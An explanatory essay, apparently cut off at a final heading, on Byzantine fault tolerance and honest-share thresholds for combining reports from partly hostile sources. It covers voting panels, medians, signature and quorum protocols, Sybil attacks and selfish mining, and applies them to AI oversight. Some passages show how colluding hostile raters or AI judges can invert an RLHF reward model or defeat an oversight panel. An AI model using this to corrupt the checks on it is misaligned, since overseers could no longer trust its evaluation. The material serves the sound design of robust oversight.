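# Honest-share thresholds and trusted anchors in oversight from partly hostile sources

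## Why reports alone cannot show which side is honest

People who oversee a system they cannot fully check usually collect several judgments of it and combine them. Companies that train chatbots pay human raters to compare answers, flight computers vote on sensor readings, and AI developers use panels of models to grade another model's work. Combining verdicts works very well if the judges make honest, unrelated mistakes, and the mathematics goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. When some judges lie, it works only under extra conditions, which computer scientists began to work out around 1980 for networks in which some machines fail in arbitrary ways.

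A *source* is anyone or anything whose reports the overseer combines, such as a computer in a network, a human rater or an AI judge. An *honest* source follows the protocol or reports its real judgment, but it may be mistaken. A *hostile* source may report anything. Computer scientists call hostile sources Byzantine, after the allegory of traitorous generals that Lamport, Shostak and Pease used in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982). James Aspnes's lecture notes, *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020), explain that a guarantee has to hold against every possible behaviour, including collusion as if one central adversary ran all the hostile sources. Here n is the number of sources, f is the number that are hostile, and h = (n − f)/n is the honest share.

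### One set of reports, two worlds

Suppose five raters compare two answers to each of a hundred questions. On every question, raters 1, 2 and 3 prefer one answer and raters 4 and 5 prefer the other. Assume for now that honest raters never make mistakes. The overseer sees a hundred three-to-two splits and wants to know which answers are better.

Two explanations fit the reports. Either the trio is honest and the pair lied a hundred times, or the pair is honest and the trio lied a hundred times. The reports are identical in both cases, but the right answers are opposite. Any rule the overseer applies to the reports gives the same output in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. Choosing at random doesn't solve this. A rule that sides with the trio with probability q is right with probability q in the first case and 1 − q in the second, so in the worse case its chance of being right is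 at most one half. More computing power won't help either, and neither will another thousand questions if the liars keep lying in the same way.

The fact that three raters outnumber two matters only if the overseer has some reason to think the liars are in the minority, and the overseer can't get that reason from the reports. It has to come from an *anchor*, which is anything that lets the overseer identify which of several self-consistent readings of the reports is the honest one. If the overseer knows that at most two of the five raters are hostile, the trio can't all be lying, so their answers stand. Here the anchor is a guaranteed honest share, and the smallest share at which a guarantee can hold is the *honest-share threshold*. The overseer might instead already know the right answer to a few of the questions, hold a small clean dataset, or have a trusted judge who can check one narrow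 claim. A hunch that the trio is more reliable is also an anchor of a sort, but it is only as good as its source.

The general form of the argument is a standard tool in distributed computing, known in Aspnes's notes as an indistinguishability proof. If a participant sees exactly the same things in two executions of a protocol, it must act the same way in both. To prove that a task needs more than a certain honest share, a theorist takes a system at exactly that share and constructs two worlds that look alike but in which the correct verdicts differ. Most of the thresholds in this field come from such pairs.

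Sometimes a proof needs a chain of possible worlds rather than a single pair. Nancy Lynch, who developed many of these proofs, describes the method in *Building a Theory of Distributed Systems* (2025). The honest computers must output 0 in the world at one end of the chain and 1 in the world at the other. Between each world and the next, at least one honest computer receives the same information, so it gives the same output in both. Because all the honest computers must agree, their output stays the same along the whole chain, which contradicts the requirements at the two ends. Lynch reports that researchers have proved hundreds of impossibility results in distributed computing, many of them based on the limited information each machine has about the others. The best-known result for hostile sources is that computers exchanging unsigned messages cannot reach agreement if a third or more of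 them are hostile.

Oversight from partly hostile sources may still be possible despite these results. Aspnes attaches a footnote to one of the impossibility proofs: "Without making additional assumptions, always a caveat when discussing impossibility." An anchor is an additional assumption, and in practice an overseer must work out which anchors it has the resources to use and grounds to believe.

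### Agreement, validity and truth

Guarantees in this literature come in three strengths, and it is easy to read a weaker one as a stronger one.

*Agreement* means that all the honest parties end up with the same result. This alone is easy to achieve, since a group of computers that always outputs "A", whatever anyone reports, is in agreement.

*Validity* means that the result reflects what the honest parties put in. The usual formal definition requires only that if every honest party starts with the same input, that input must be the output. This rules out the "always A" trick but does not constrain the output when the honest parties start with different inputs.

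*Truth* means the result is correct, and neither of the other two implies it. If all the honest raters share a misconception about tax law, validity requires the wrong verdict.

Lamport and colleagues wanted the loyal generals to settle on one plan and a few traitors to be unable to push them into a bad one. They made the first condition precise but said the second was hard to formalise because it would require defining a bad plan, which they did not attempt. Instead, they proposed a majority vote, arguing that a few traitors can swing it only when the loyal generals are almost evenly split, in which case neither plan counts as bad.

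That argument is fair for generals choosing between attack and retreat, where the loyal opinions are all there is to go on, but it doesn't carry over to questions of fact. Honest reviewers may split evenly on whether a proof contains an error, even though there is a correct answer. A single liar can then tip the group into a false conclusion without violating any agreement or validity condition. Much of the difficulty in applying results from computer networks to human raters and AI judges arises because an overseer needs the right answer, while computers in a network mostly need to act alike.

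### Why a median resists liars and a mean does not

The rule for combining reports still matters a lot. Suppose four honest raters give an answer scores of 6, 7, 7 and 8 on an open-ended scale, for a mean of 7. If a fifth, hostile rater reports 1,000, the mean jumps to 205.6. The hostile rater can make the mean equal any target T by reporting 5T − 28.

The median, the middle report when all are sorted by value, is still 7. With an odd number n of reports, at least (n + 1)/2 are at or below the median and at least (n + 1)/2 are at or above it. A hostile minority has at most (n − 1)/2 members, so each of these groups includes at least one honest report. The median therefore lies within the range of the honest reports, however extreme the false ones are.

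Statisticians express the difference as a *breakdown point*, the smallest hostile share that can make a method's error arbitrarily large. It is effectively zero for the mean, since one liar is enough in a group of any size, and one half for the median. No rule whose output shifts along with the reports can do better than one half, as the two-worlds argument shows. Suppose five raters report scores near 7 and another five report scores near 1,007. Either group could be the honest one, and no single output is close to both sets of scores.

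Even when the median stays within the range of honest scores, a hostile minority can move it toward whichever honest score suits it best. If three honest raters give 2, 5 and 9 and two hostile raters both report 1,000, the median is 9 instead of the honest raters' median of 5. The shift can be larger when honest raters disagree widely.

When there are only two options, coded as 0 and 1, the median is whichever answer has more votes, so taking the median is the same as majority voting. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that majority voting makes the fewest errors of any rule when the voters are independent and equally accurate, each is right more often than not, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. *Designing Stable Elections* (2020), a survey, considers all "balanced" rules, under which each option wins in half of the possible combinations of votes.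 Among these, majority voting leaves the fewest combinations in which an adversary who can change k votes could alter the outcome.

### When honest raters make mistakes

So far we have assumed that honest raters in the two-option case never make mistakes, which means a bare majority of them is enough. Real raters do make mistakes, so the honest majority must be larger to outvote the liars.

If nine judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of at least five is right about 90% of the time. If three of the nine are hostile and always vote for the wrong answer, the majority is right only when at least five of the six remaining judges are right. The chance of that is 6 × 0.7⁵ × 0.3 + 0.7⁶, or about 42%, which is worse than a coin toss even though two thirds of the panel is honest and better than chance.

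A larger panel makes things worse. With 99 judges, of whom 66 are honest, the majority is right only about 19% of the time. The correct answer receives on average a share hp of the votes, where p is the accuracy of the honest judges. As the panel grows, the actual share settles closer and closer to that average. So a large panel gets the right answer when hp > 1/2, which is to say when

h > 1/(2p).

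When raters are right 70% of the time (p = 0.7), the honest share has to exceed 71%. The threshold falls to 56% if they are right 90% of the time and rises to 83% if they are right 60% of the time. It approaches 100% as accuracy falls towards 50%.

Replacing majority voting with another rule wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose the overseer sees the votes on one question, cannot tell the raters apart, and knows only that each is honest with probability h. If h = 1/(2p) and hostile raters always vote wrongly, the votes split evenly on average whether A or B is better, so they carry no information for any rule to use. Below that threshold, hostile raters can produce the same even split by voting wrongly only some of the time. This is the two-worlds argument again, with probabilities in place of fixed reports. A record over many questions can show that certain raters vote as a bloc, but by itself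 it doesn't show whether the bloc is lying or just well informed.

The calculation assumes that hostile raters know the right answer, but sometimes they won't. *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (Kailkhura, Han and colleagues, 2013) studies sensors that each decide whether a signal is present and send one bit to a central computer. The hostile sensors are as fallible as the honest ones, and the worst they can do is reverse their own guesses. The central computer can lose all information only when at least half the sensors are hostile, whatever their accuracy. When more than half are hostile, they can cause this without reversing every report. If 60% are hostile, for example, reversing five reports in six is enough.

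A panel of nine judges with three hostile members of this weaker kind reaches the right verdict about 67% of the time, compared with 42% when the hostile members know the truth, so how much the liars know matters about as much as how many there are. The 42% figure is safer to plan with when the sources may understand the work better than the overseer does.

All of these numbers also depend on errors being independent. *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* gives the extreme case in which all voters cast the same vote, which is right with probability p, so a thousand voters are exactly as reliable as one. Judges who share training or sources fall somewhere between this case and full independence.

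### Learning a reward from comparisons

The most consequential use of combined human judgments in AI is probably reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a language model to produce answers that people prefer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual procedure. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, which is easier than writing an ideal answer. Developers then fit a *reward model*, which gives each answer a score R, on the assumption that

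P(A preferred to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model. Equal scores give a 50% chance either way, and a gap of 0.85 gives a 70% chance that the rater picks the higher-scoring answer. The model is fitted by choosing the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Only differences between scores matter, since adding ten points to every answer's score changes no prediction. In the last step, the developers train the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

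In this basic form, the model doesn't account for dishonest raters. It assumes that all raters share one reward function and treats any disagreement as noise. If two answers have a true reward gap of 0.85 and a third of the raters reverse their honest judgments, the better answer wins only about 57% of comparisons and the fitted gap shrinks to 0.27. If half the raters do this, every pair of answers comes out at 50%, and the comparisons no longer show which answer is better. Giving each rater a separate trust score, negative for suspected liars, still doesn't show which side is honest, because reversing the signs of the reward and all the trust scores together leaves the predicted data unchanged.

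If the hostile third instead knows which answer is better and always picks the worse one, the better answer wins only 47% of comparisons. The fitted gap is −0.13, so the reward model scores the worse answer higher. The language model trains on that score, and the penalty for drift only slows its shift toward worse answers.

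## Agreement among computers when some of them lie

Using the median or a majority vote assumes that everyone who applies it has the same reports. An overseer with one inbox can rely on this, but computers that have to coordinate among themselves can't, because a hostile computer can send different reports to different computers.

Suppose three computers keep time by exchanging clock readings and setting their clocks to the median. Two are honest, and their clocks show 10 and 12 seconds past the minute. The third is hostile and reports 8 to the first and 14 to the second. The first takes the median of 8, 10 and 12, which is 10, and the second takes the median of 10, 12 and 14, which is 12. Both medians lie within the honest range, but neither honest computer has adjusted its clock, and the two will stay two seconds apart however often they repeat the exchange.

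Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, studied this problem for systems with several redundant processors, which have to settle on clock times and sensor readings. Lamport recalled in a later note that people had generally assumed three processors could tolerate one faulty one, until Pease and colleagues showed that they can't. Two years later the same three researchers retold the problem as a story about generals camped around an enemy city, who can communicate only by messenger. A loyal general stands for an honest source and a traitor for a hostile one. A commander sends an order to n − 1 lieutenants, and Lamport and colleagues set two conditions:

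1. All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
2. If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sent.

These conditions are agreement and validity, applied to a single sender. Computer scientists now call the task *broadcast*. If the commander is a traitor, validity doesn't apply, and the loyal lieutenants can follow any order as long as they all follow the same one.

To combine everyone's opinions, each general takes a turn as commander and broadcasts his own. All the loyal generals then hold the same list of n reports, so they reach the same result if they apply the same rule, such as taking the median. A traitor's entry in the list can be anything. As Lamport and colleagues point out for a missile defence system, the method ensures only that all the processors use the same radar reading, so the system also needs several radars. Connecting every processor to the same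 wire cannot replace the method, because a faulty sensor can send a borderline signal that some processors read as 0 and others as 1.

### Three generals and one traitor

In the simplest version, messages carry no signatures, and the sender has complete control over their contents. Lamport and colleagues call these oral messages and assume that each one arrives, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that the receiver notices if an expected message is missing.

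Lieutenant 1 receives the order "attack" from the commander. To check it, he asks Lieutenant 2, who replies, "He told me to retreat." Lieutenant 1 would receive these same two messages whether the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 2 is lying about what he heard, or the commander gave the two lieutenants different orders and Lieutenant 2 is reporting his accurately.

If a loyal commander orders an attack, validity requires Lieutenant 1 to attack. Lieutenant 1 can't tell whether the commander is loyal, so he has to attack whenever the commander tells him to, whatever Lieutenant 2 says. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 has to retreat whenever the commander tells him to. A traitorous commander can therefore make the two loyal lieutenants act differently by sending "attack" to Lieutenant 1 and "retreat" to Lieutenant 2, even though two thirds of the generals are loyal.

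More rounds of questions don't help, but proving this takes a more careful argument. Lamport and colleagues warn readers to be very suspicious of informal reasoning here, because they had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. Pease and colleagues gave a rigorous proof in 1980, and Fischer, Lynch and Merritt simplified it in 1985, according to *Lecture 10*, a set of cryptography course notes. Katz (2021) presents a compact version in *Broadcast and Byzantine Agreement*.

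Suppose there are programs for a commander and two lieutenants that cope with any one traitor. Four copies of these programs are connected in a ring in this order: a commander with the order "attack", Lieutenant 1, Lieutenant 2, and a commander with the order "retreat", which is connected back to the first commander. Each program is designed to exchange messages with two others, and each has two neighbours, so all four run normally. Each copy of the commander treats the other copy as one of the lieutenants.

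The lieutenants' position in this ring matches three real situations:

- The commander is a traitor who runs both copies of the commander's program on his own machine. Both lieutenants are loyal, so they must obey the same order.
- Lieutenant 2 is a traitor who runs his own program and the retreat-commander. The real commander is loyal and has ordered an attack, so Lieutenant 1 must attack.
- Lieutenant 1 is a traitor who runs his own program and the attack-commander. The real commander is loyal and has ordered a retreat, so Lieutenant 2 must retreat.

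A loyal lieutenant receives the same messages as he would in the ring, so the ring has to meet all three requirements. The ring cannot meet them, because the lieutenants cannot attack and retreat while obeying the same order, so no such programs exist, however many rounds they run.

The result extends to larger groups. Suppose a method let 30 generals cope with 10 traitors. Three computers could then each play the part of ten generals. One hostile computer would control ten traitors, which the method tolerates, so three computers could cope with one hostile member, and the ring argument rules that out. In general, broadcast with unsigned messages requires

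n > 3f,

or an honest share above two thirds.

Settling for approximate agreement doesn't lower the threshold. Suppose the lieutenants only had to attack within ten minutes of one another, and within ten minutes of the time a loyal commander named. Lamport and colleagues show that if three generals had a method for doing this, they could use it to solve the original problem. The commander names 1:00 to mean "attack" and 2:00 to mean "retreat". A lieutenant whose time is 1:10 or earlier attacks, and one whose time is 1:50 or later retreats. Anyone in between copies the other lieutenant's decision, or retreats if the other is undecided too. Two loyal lieutenants' times are never more than ten minutes apart, so one can't decide to attack while the other decides to retreat.

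### Four generals and one traitor

With a fourth general, two rounds of unsigned messages are enough. The commander sends his order to the three lieutenants, and each lieutenant then tells the other two what he heard. Each obeys the majority of the commander's order to him and the two reports from the other lieutenants. If there is no majority, he retreats.

Suppose first that Lieutenant 3 is the traitor. The commander orders all three to attack. Lieutenants 1 and 2 pass this on accurately, while Lieutenant 3 tells both of them that his order was to retreat. Now suppose the commander is the traitor, and he sends "attack" to Lieutenants 1 and 2 and "retreat" to Lieutenant 3. All three lieutenants pass on what they heard. The loyal lieutenants end up with these reports:

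| Traitor | Loyal lieutenant | Order from the commander | Reports from the other two | Obeys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant 3 | 1 | attack | attack (from 2), retreat (from 3) | attack |
| Lieutenant 3 | 2 | attack | attack (from 1), retreat (from 3) | attack |
| Commander | 1 | attack | attack (from 2), retreat (from 3) | attack |
| Commander | 2 | attack | attack (from 1), retreat (from 3) | attack |
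| Commander | 3 | retreat | attack (from 1), attack (from 2) | attack |

Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both cases, so he still doesn't know who the traitor is, but he doesn't need to. If another lieutenant is lying, the commander's order and the other loyal lieutenant's report outvote the false report. If the commander is lying, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they end up with the same three reports and reach the same decision. If the commander sent three different orders, they would all find no majority and retreat.

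According to Lamport's note on the 1982 paper by Lamport and colleagues, Shostak devised the four-processor algorithm and Pease generalised it. In the general version, each lieutenant passes on his order by acting as the commander in a smaller copy of the procedure that tolerates one fewer traitor. If the original commander is a traitor, removing him leaves n − 1 generals with at most f − 1 traitors. The condition n > 3f implies n − 1 > 3(f − 1), so the smaller copies work and the loyal lieutenants receive identical lists of reports. If the commander is loyal, most lieutenants are loyal too, and their accurate reports win the vote.

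The procedure takes f + 1 rounds, but the number of messages grows quickly. Four generals with one traitor need 9 messages, seven with two traitors need 156, and ten with three traitors need 3,609. Later protocols need far fewer. Katz describes the phase-king protocol of Berman, Garay and Perry, which has the same threshold, n > 3f. In this protocol, f + 1 computers take turns as "king". In each turn, all the computers exchange values and then compare what they received. A computer keeps its value if at least n − f computers support it, and otherwise adopts the king's. At least one king is honest, and after that king's turn all the honest computers hold the same value. That value then has enough support for them to ignore any later king. For ten computers with three traitors, this takes 765 messages, including the commander's original order.

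### What a signature changes

A digital signature prevents Lieutenant 2 from misreporting his order. The commander signs each order with a private key that only he has, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Lamport and colleagues assume that nobody can forge a loyal general's signature or alter a signed message without detection. Traitors may share their keys and sign on each other's behalf.

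With signed orders, three generals can cope with one traitor. If the commander signs "attack" for Lieutenant 1 and "retreat" for Lieutenant 2, the lieutenants exchange the signed orders. Each holds two contradictory orders that only the commander could have signed, so both know he is the traitor and retreat by default. If the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 2 is the traitor, Lieutenant 2 has no signed order to retreat and cannot forge one.

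The ring argument fails at the same point. It needed a traitorous Lieutenant 2 to run a copy of the commander's program with the opposite order. When the programs use signatures, that copy has to sign "retreat" as the commander, and Lieutenant 2 doesn't have the commander's key. A traitorous commander can still run both copies with his own key. But then the lieutenants only have to agree with each other, which they can do by comparing signed orders. As Katz explains, the proof depends on hostile parties being able to imitate honest ones, and signatures prevent that.

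This only works if all parties hold the same public key for each participant, which Katz calls crucial. If Lieutenants 1 and 2 have different keys on file for the commander, one may accept an order that the other rejects as a forgery. Before the protocol begins, someone has to hand out the keys correctly and make sure each belongs to a different person.

### The signature-chain protocol, round by round

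With more than one traitor, timing becomes a problem. If lieutenants collected signed orders until a deadline, a traitorous commander could wait until the last moment and send a signed order to Lieutenant 1 alone. Lieutenant 1 would obey it but have no time to pass it on, so the others would retreat by default.

Lamport and colleagues devised a signed protocol in which lieutenants add their own signatures to an order as they pass it along. Dolev and Strong (1982), in *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement*, tied the number of signatures explicitly to the round in which an order arrives. Their protocol works like this:

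1. In round 1, the commander signs his order and sends it to every lieutenant.
2. A lieutenant accepts an order in round k only if it carries k signatures from different generals, starting with the commander's. He then adds his own signature and sends the order to everyone else in the next round.
3. After round f + 1, a lieutenant who has accepted exactly one order obeys it. One who has accepted none, or more than one, retreats.

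Suppose there are four generals, and the commander and Lieutenant 3 are traitors, so f = 2 and there are three rounds. In round 1, the commander sends a signed "attack" order to Lieutenant 3 only. In round 2, Lieutenant 3 adds his signature and sends the order to Lieutenant 1 but not to Lieutenant 2. Lieutenant 1 counts two signatures in round 2, accepts the order and adds his own signature. In round 3, Lieutenant 2 receives the order from Lieutenant 1 with three signatures and accepts it too, so both loyal lieutenants attack.

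The traitors might instead hold the order back until round 3, when Lieutenant 1 can no longer warn anyone. But an order needs three signatures in round 3, and the two traitors can supply only two, so Lieutenant 1 rejects it and both loyal lieutenants retreat.

With signed orders, f + 1 rounds are enough for any number f of traitors. If a loyal lieutenant accepts an order before the last round, he can add his signature and pass it on, and everyone else will accept it. If he accepts it in the last round, it carries f + 1 signatures, so at least one signer is loyal and has already sent the order to everyone. Either way, the order reaches all the loyal lieutenants. Validity also holds, because a loyal commander signs only one order and nobody can forge his signature on another.

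A lieutenant never needs to pass on more than two orders, because two are enough to expose the commander. This keeps the number of messages to the order of n², whereas all earlier algorithms needed exponentially many. Katz gives a version that runs for n − 1 rounds and works for any number of traitors, so people can use it without knowing how many there are.

Dolev and Strong also proved that no protocol can guarantee broadcast in f or fewer rounds, whatever kinds of message it uses. This holds even if the hostile computers do nothing worse than fail to pass messages on. Randomised protocols can finish sooner on average. *Synchronous Byzantine Agreement with Expected O(1) Rounds, Expected O(n^2) Communication* gives one that needs an honest majority and takes an average of 10 rounds if the adversary picks its hostile computers in advance, or 16 if it can choose them during the run.

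The chain protocol also protects only those who take part while it is running. An order with two signatures counts in round 2 but not in round 3, and the signatures don't show when it arrived. An overseer who reads the records afterwards has to rely on the participants to know when each order arrived, and if most of them are hostile, they can lie about it.

### Why combining opinions still takes an honest majority

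Broadcast concerns what one party said, whereas in *Byzantine agreement* every party starts with its own input, such as a vote or a measurement. The honest parties' outputs must satisfy both agreement and validity. Signatures help less with this task than with broadcast.

Suppose that up to two of four computers may be hostile. A and B have the input 0, while C and D have the input 1. If C and D are hostile but follow the protocol exactly, as honest computers with the input 1 would, then all the honest inputs are 0, and validity requires A and B to output 0. If instead A and B are hostile and follow the protocol exactly, C and D must output 1. Now suppose that all four are honest. They send the same messages as in the first two cases, so A and B output 0, C and D output 1, and there is no agreement.

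Nobody in this example forged a message, or even told two people different things. The hostile computers only had to give the wrong input and sign it, so signatures couldn't have exposed them. An honest majority is therefore necessary:

n > 2f.

An honest majority is also enough if every computer can sign its messages and messages arrive on time. Each computer broadcasts its input, so all the honest computers hold the same list of inputs and output the majority value. If the honest computers all have the same input, they output that value.

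Signatures give an overseer a dependable record of who said what. A rater who gives one verdict to the developer and the opposite to an auditor leaves proof of it. But if half the raters sign one verdict and half sign the other, the signatures don't show which half is honest.

These thresholds have not changed since the 1980s. *Optimal Subcubic Byzantine Agreement with Plain PKI* (2026) restates both, one third without any setup and one half with signatures, and looks for more efficient ways to reach one half. PKI stands for public-key infrastructure, a shared directory of each party's public key.

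### When nobody knows how long messages will take

All the protocols so far run in rounds, so everyone has to know how long to wait before treating a missing message as a refusal to send. On the internet, or with human raters who answer when they have time, there may be no limit on how long a message takes. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988), in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, study two cases between perfect timing and none. In one, delays have a limit that nobody knows. In the other, the limit is known but holds only after some unknown moment, before which messages may arrive late or never. In both cases agreement again requires n > 3f, even when everyone can sign messages.

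The number comes from how many replies a computer can safely wait for. If f of the n computers are hostile, they may never answer, so a computer must be ready to act on n − f replies or it may wait forever. But the f computers it hasn't heard from may be honest and slow, in which case all the hostile ones are among those that replied.

A set of replies large enough to act on is a *quorum*. Suppose one honest computer decides on 0 after n − f computers have backed 0, and another decides on 1 after n − f have backed 1. The two quorums contain 2(n − f) members between them, but there are only n computers, so at least

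2(n − f) − n = n − 2f

belong to both. Those computers backed both values, which honest ones never do. If n − 2f is greater than f, at least one of them would have to be honest, so the conflicting decisions can't happen. The condition n − 2f > f is the same as n > 3f.

With four computers and one traitor, quorums have three members and any two quorums share at least two, so at least one shared member is honest. With three computers and one traitor, quorums have two members and may share only the traitor, who can sign one vote for 0 and another for 1. Together, the two signed votes would prove the lie, but on a slow network both honest computers may decide before anyone sees both votes.

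Quorum overlap shows why one natural kind of protocol needs n > 3f, and Dwork and colleagues prove that every protocol does. Suppose there are three computers, P, Q and R. If R is dead and P and Q both have the input 0, they must eventually decide on 0 without hearing from R. If P is dead and Q and R both have the input 1, they must decide on 1 without hearing from P. Now suppose all three are running, P has the input 0, R has the input 1, and Q is hostile. The network delays all messages between P and R until both have decided. Q acts toward P as if Q's input were 0, and toward R as if it were 1. P then decides on 0, as in the first case, and R decides on 1, as in the second. Signatures wouldn't prevent this, because Q doesn't need to forge anything.

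Dwork and colleagues reject setting a deadline anyway and treating any processor that misses it as faulty, because a deadline that is too short could soon make every processor count as faulty. An overseer who discards late answers faces the same risk on a smaller scale. If 10 of 100 raters are hostile and make sure to answer on time, but 30 honest raters miss the deadline, the hostile share of the remaining answers rises from 10% to about 14%.

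Dwork and colleagues cite earlier results showing that no deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement if message delays may stay unlimited forever and even one computer might stop. With partial synchrony, a protocol can avoid contradictory decisions however badly the network behaves, and it finishes once messages start arriving on time.

### When only some parties can sign

In many networks, some computers have registered keys and others don't. In a proof-of-stake blockchain such as Ethereum, the validators who vote on new blocks have registered keys, while other computers come and go without them. In *Byzantine Consensus in the Partially Authenticated Setting*, Lenzen, Loss and colleagues (2026) worked out how many hostile parties such a network can tolerate when s of its n parties have registered keys, everyone knows which parties have them, and messages arrive on time.

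The first result is credited to Dolev and Strong, who showed that broadcast works if at least f + 1 parties can sign. An unregistered party can't add a signature to an order, but it can pass the order to the registered parties. At least one of them is honest and will sign it and send it to everyone. This adds a step to each round, but the chain protocol is otherwise unchanged.

Lenzen and colleagues show that broadcast can work even if every registered party is hostile, including the sender. If the sender is registered, their protocol works whenever

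3f < n + 2s.

In a network of 100 parties of which 40 are registered, the older condition allows 39 hostile parties and the new one allows 59. In the first of the protocol's two stages, the parties pass signed chains around, and each ends up with a value and a grade showing whether it can be sure the others have the same value. If even one registered party is honest, all honest parties finish with the same value and a high grade. In the second stage, the unregistered parties run an unsigned agreement protocol among themselves, and only parties with a low grade use the result. A low grade can occur only if all 40 registered parties are hostile. That leaves at most 19 hostile parties among the 60 unregistered ones, which is less than a third, so the unsigned protocol works.

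The gain is much smaller when everyone has an input of their own. For agreement, or for broadcast from a sender without a key, Lenzen and colleagues prove that a protocol exists only if

f < s/2 or f < n/3.

In the first option, the registered parties agree among themselves and send the result to everyone else, who take the majority of what they receive. In the second, the parties ignore the keys. In the network of 100 with 40 registered parties, the limit is 33 hostile parties, the same as without signatures. Keys help only when more than about two thirds of the parties have them, and with 80 registered parties the limit rises to 39. A few verified identities can therefore help a lot in getting one source's message intact through a hostile network, but they do little to help the whole group combine its opinions.

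The limit for registered senders is less final than the others. If only one or two parties lack keys, broadcast from a registered sender works with any number of hostile parties. With three or more unregistered parties, Lenzen and colleagues prove that the limit holds for protocols that never fail, but only in a model where the adversary learns everyone's private information except signing keys at the end of each round. Even in that model, a protocol can exceed the limit if it accepts a small risk of failure. In their example, the parties pass on signed values for R rounds, and a shared random coin then picks one of those rounds as the cut-off. A hostile sender can cause disagreement only if the coin picks one of two particular rounds, so the chance of failure is at most 2/R, or 1% for 200 rounds. It is an open question whether cryptographic tools that rely on longer-lasting secrets could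 do better.

The table assumes that nobody can forge a signature and that receivers always know who sent them a direct message.

| Setting | Threshold | Trusted in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcast or agreement without signatures | n > 3f | A known limit on message delays |
| Broadcast when everyone can sign | Any f | The same list of public keys for everyone; a known limit on delays |
| Agreement when everyone can sign | n > 2f | The same list of public keys for everyone; a known limit on delays |
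| Agreement with no known limit on delays, with or without signatures | n > 3f | Messages eventually arrive on time |
| Broadcast from a registered sender when s parties can sign | 3f < n + 2s | Public keys for those s parties; a known limit on delays |
| Agreement when s parties can sign | f < s/2 or f < n/3 | Public keys for those s parties; a known limit on delays |

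## Registered identities, fake accounts and agreement across groups

Every threshold so far counts each source as a separate party, but a person can open a second online account in minutes. Suppose 49 honest people and one hostile person sign up to rate a chatbot's answers, and the hostile person opens 51 accounts. Only one person in fifty is hostile, but that person holds 51 of the 100 votes. Signatures don't help, because each account can have its own valid key.

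### One attacker, many names

Douceur named this kind of forgery in *The Sybil Attack* (2002). He argued that strangers on a large network can't prevent it unless a central authority vouches that each identity belongs to a different party.

Without an authority, a computer can only test newcomers itself or take other participants' word for them. A test can show that two names belong to different parties only if one party couldn't pass it twice at the same time, so it must use up something scarce, such as computing power. But the weakest honest participant must also be able to pass. If that participant has a cheap phone, someone with a computer 200 times as fast can pass as 200 people. All the tests must also happen at once, or an attacker can pass one and then reuse the computer to pass the next under another name, without limit.

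Letting members vouch for newcomers helps an attacker get more names accepted. If ten vouchers are enough, an attacker with ten accepted names can use them to admit any number of others. Even an attacker with one ordinary computer can get extra names accepted if the honest members run their tests at different times. With 1,000 honest members, the attacker can approach 100 groups of ten, one after another, under a different name each time, and end up with 100 accepted names. If each hostile party can hold g names, a system that tolerates a hostile share φ of names tolerates only a share φ/g of hostile parties. With 100 names each, a limit of one third falls to a third of 1%.

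Some systems depend on an identity authority indirectly. For example, a network that tells computers apart by their internet addresses relies on the organisations that assign them. Douceur warns that an apparently unrelated change to how addresses work can remove the protection against fake identities.

An authority still has to make sure that each party gets only one certificate, and *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offers no method for doing this. In practice someone has to check by hand or in person, which can be slow and expensive. The authority also has to discover and cancel lost or stolen identities.

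### Counting computing power instead of names

Bitcoin has no authority that registers its participants, and its design gives influence to computing power rather than to names. Its ledger is a chain of blocks, each containing a set of transactions. Participants called miners must solve a puzzle by trial and error to add a block, a requirement known as *proof of work*. The network adjusts the difficulty so that someone succeeds about every ten minutes. A miner with 2% of the computing power finds about 2% of the blocks, regardless of how many names the miner uses.

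If two miners extend the chain at about the same time, it splits into two branches, and miners following the protocol build on the longer one. The system is therefore secure only if honest miners hold a majority of the computing power. A group with more than half could extend its own branch faster than everyone else combined and exclude any transaction it chose.

Eyal and Sirer (2013), in *Majority is not Enough*, showed that a smaller group can profit from breaking the rules. In *selfish mining*, a group of miners (a pool) finds a block, keeps it secret and builds on it while the honest miners keep working on the public chain. If the pool gets two or more blocks ahead, it can wait until the others have almost caught up and then publish its longer branch. Everyone switches to that branch, and the honest miners' recent blocks earn nothing.

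The risky moment comes when the pool has only one secret block and an honest miner finds a competing one. The pool then publishes immediately, and the two branches are tied. Let α be the pool's share of all computing power and γ the share of honest power that builds on the pool's branch during a tie. Selfish mining earns the pool more than its fair share when

α > (1 − γ)/(3 − 2γ).

If no honest miner picks the pool's branch, the threshold is one third. It falls to one quarter if half of them do, and to zero if they all do. Even if none do, a pool with 40% of the mining power ends up with about 48% of the blocks in the final chain.

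These extra earnings threaten the honest majority. Miners who want to maximise their income have a reason to join the pool, and above the threshold each member earns more as the pool grows, so it could keep growing until it has a majority. A condition such as "most miners are honest" is safe only if those miners would stay honest when cheating pays better.

Fake identities can still affect mining through the network that distributes blocks. A pool can add many nodes that have no computing power but relay its own blocks and ignore competing ones, which brings γ close to 1 and the threshold close to zero. Eyal and Sirer proposed that miners choose at random between tied branches, which would make γ one half and the threshold one quarter. At the time, some pools already held more than a quarter of the computing power, and occasionally more than a third.

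Proof of work suits a ledger because the network mainly needs everyone to settle on the same history. It is a poor way to combine judgments, because having a faster computer doesn't make someone a better judge of an essay. Rating systems therefore mostly count accounts, and have to deal with fake accounts in other ways.

### Votes on a public leaderboard

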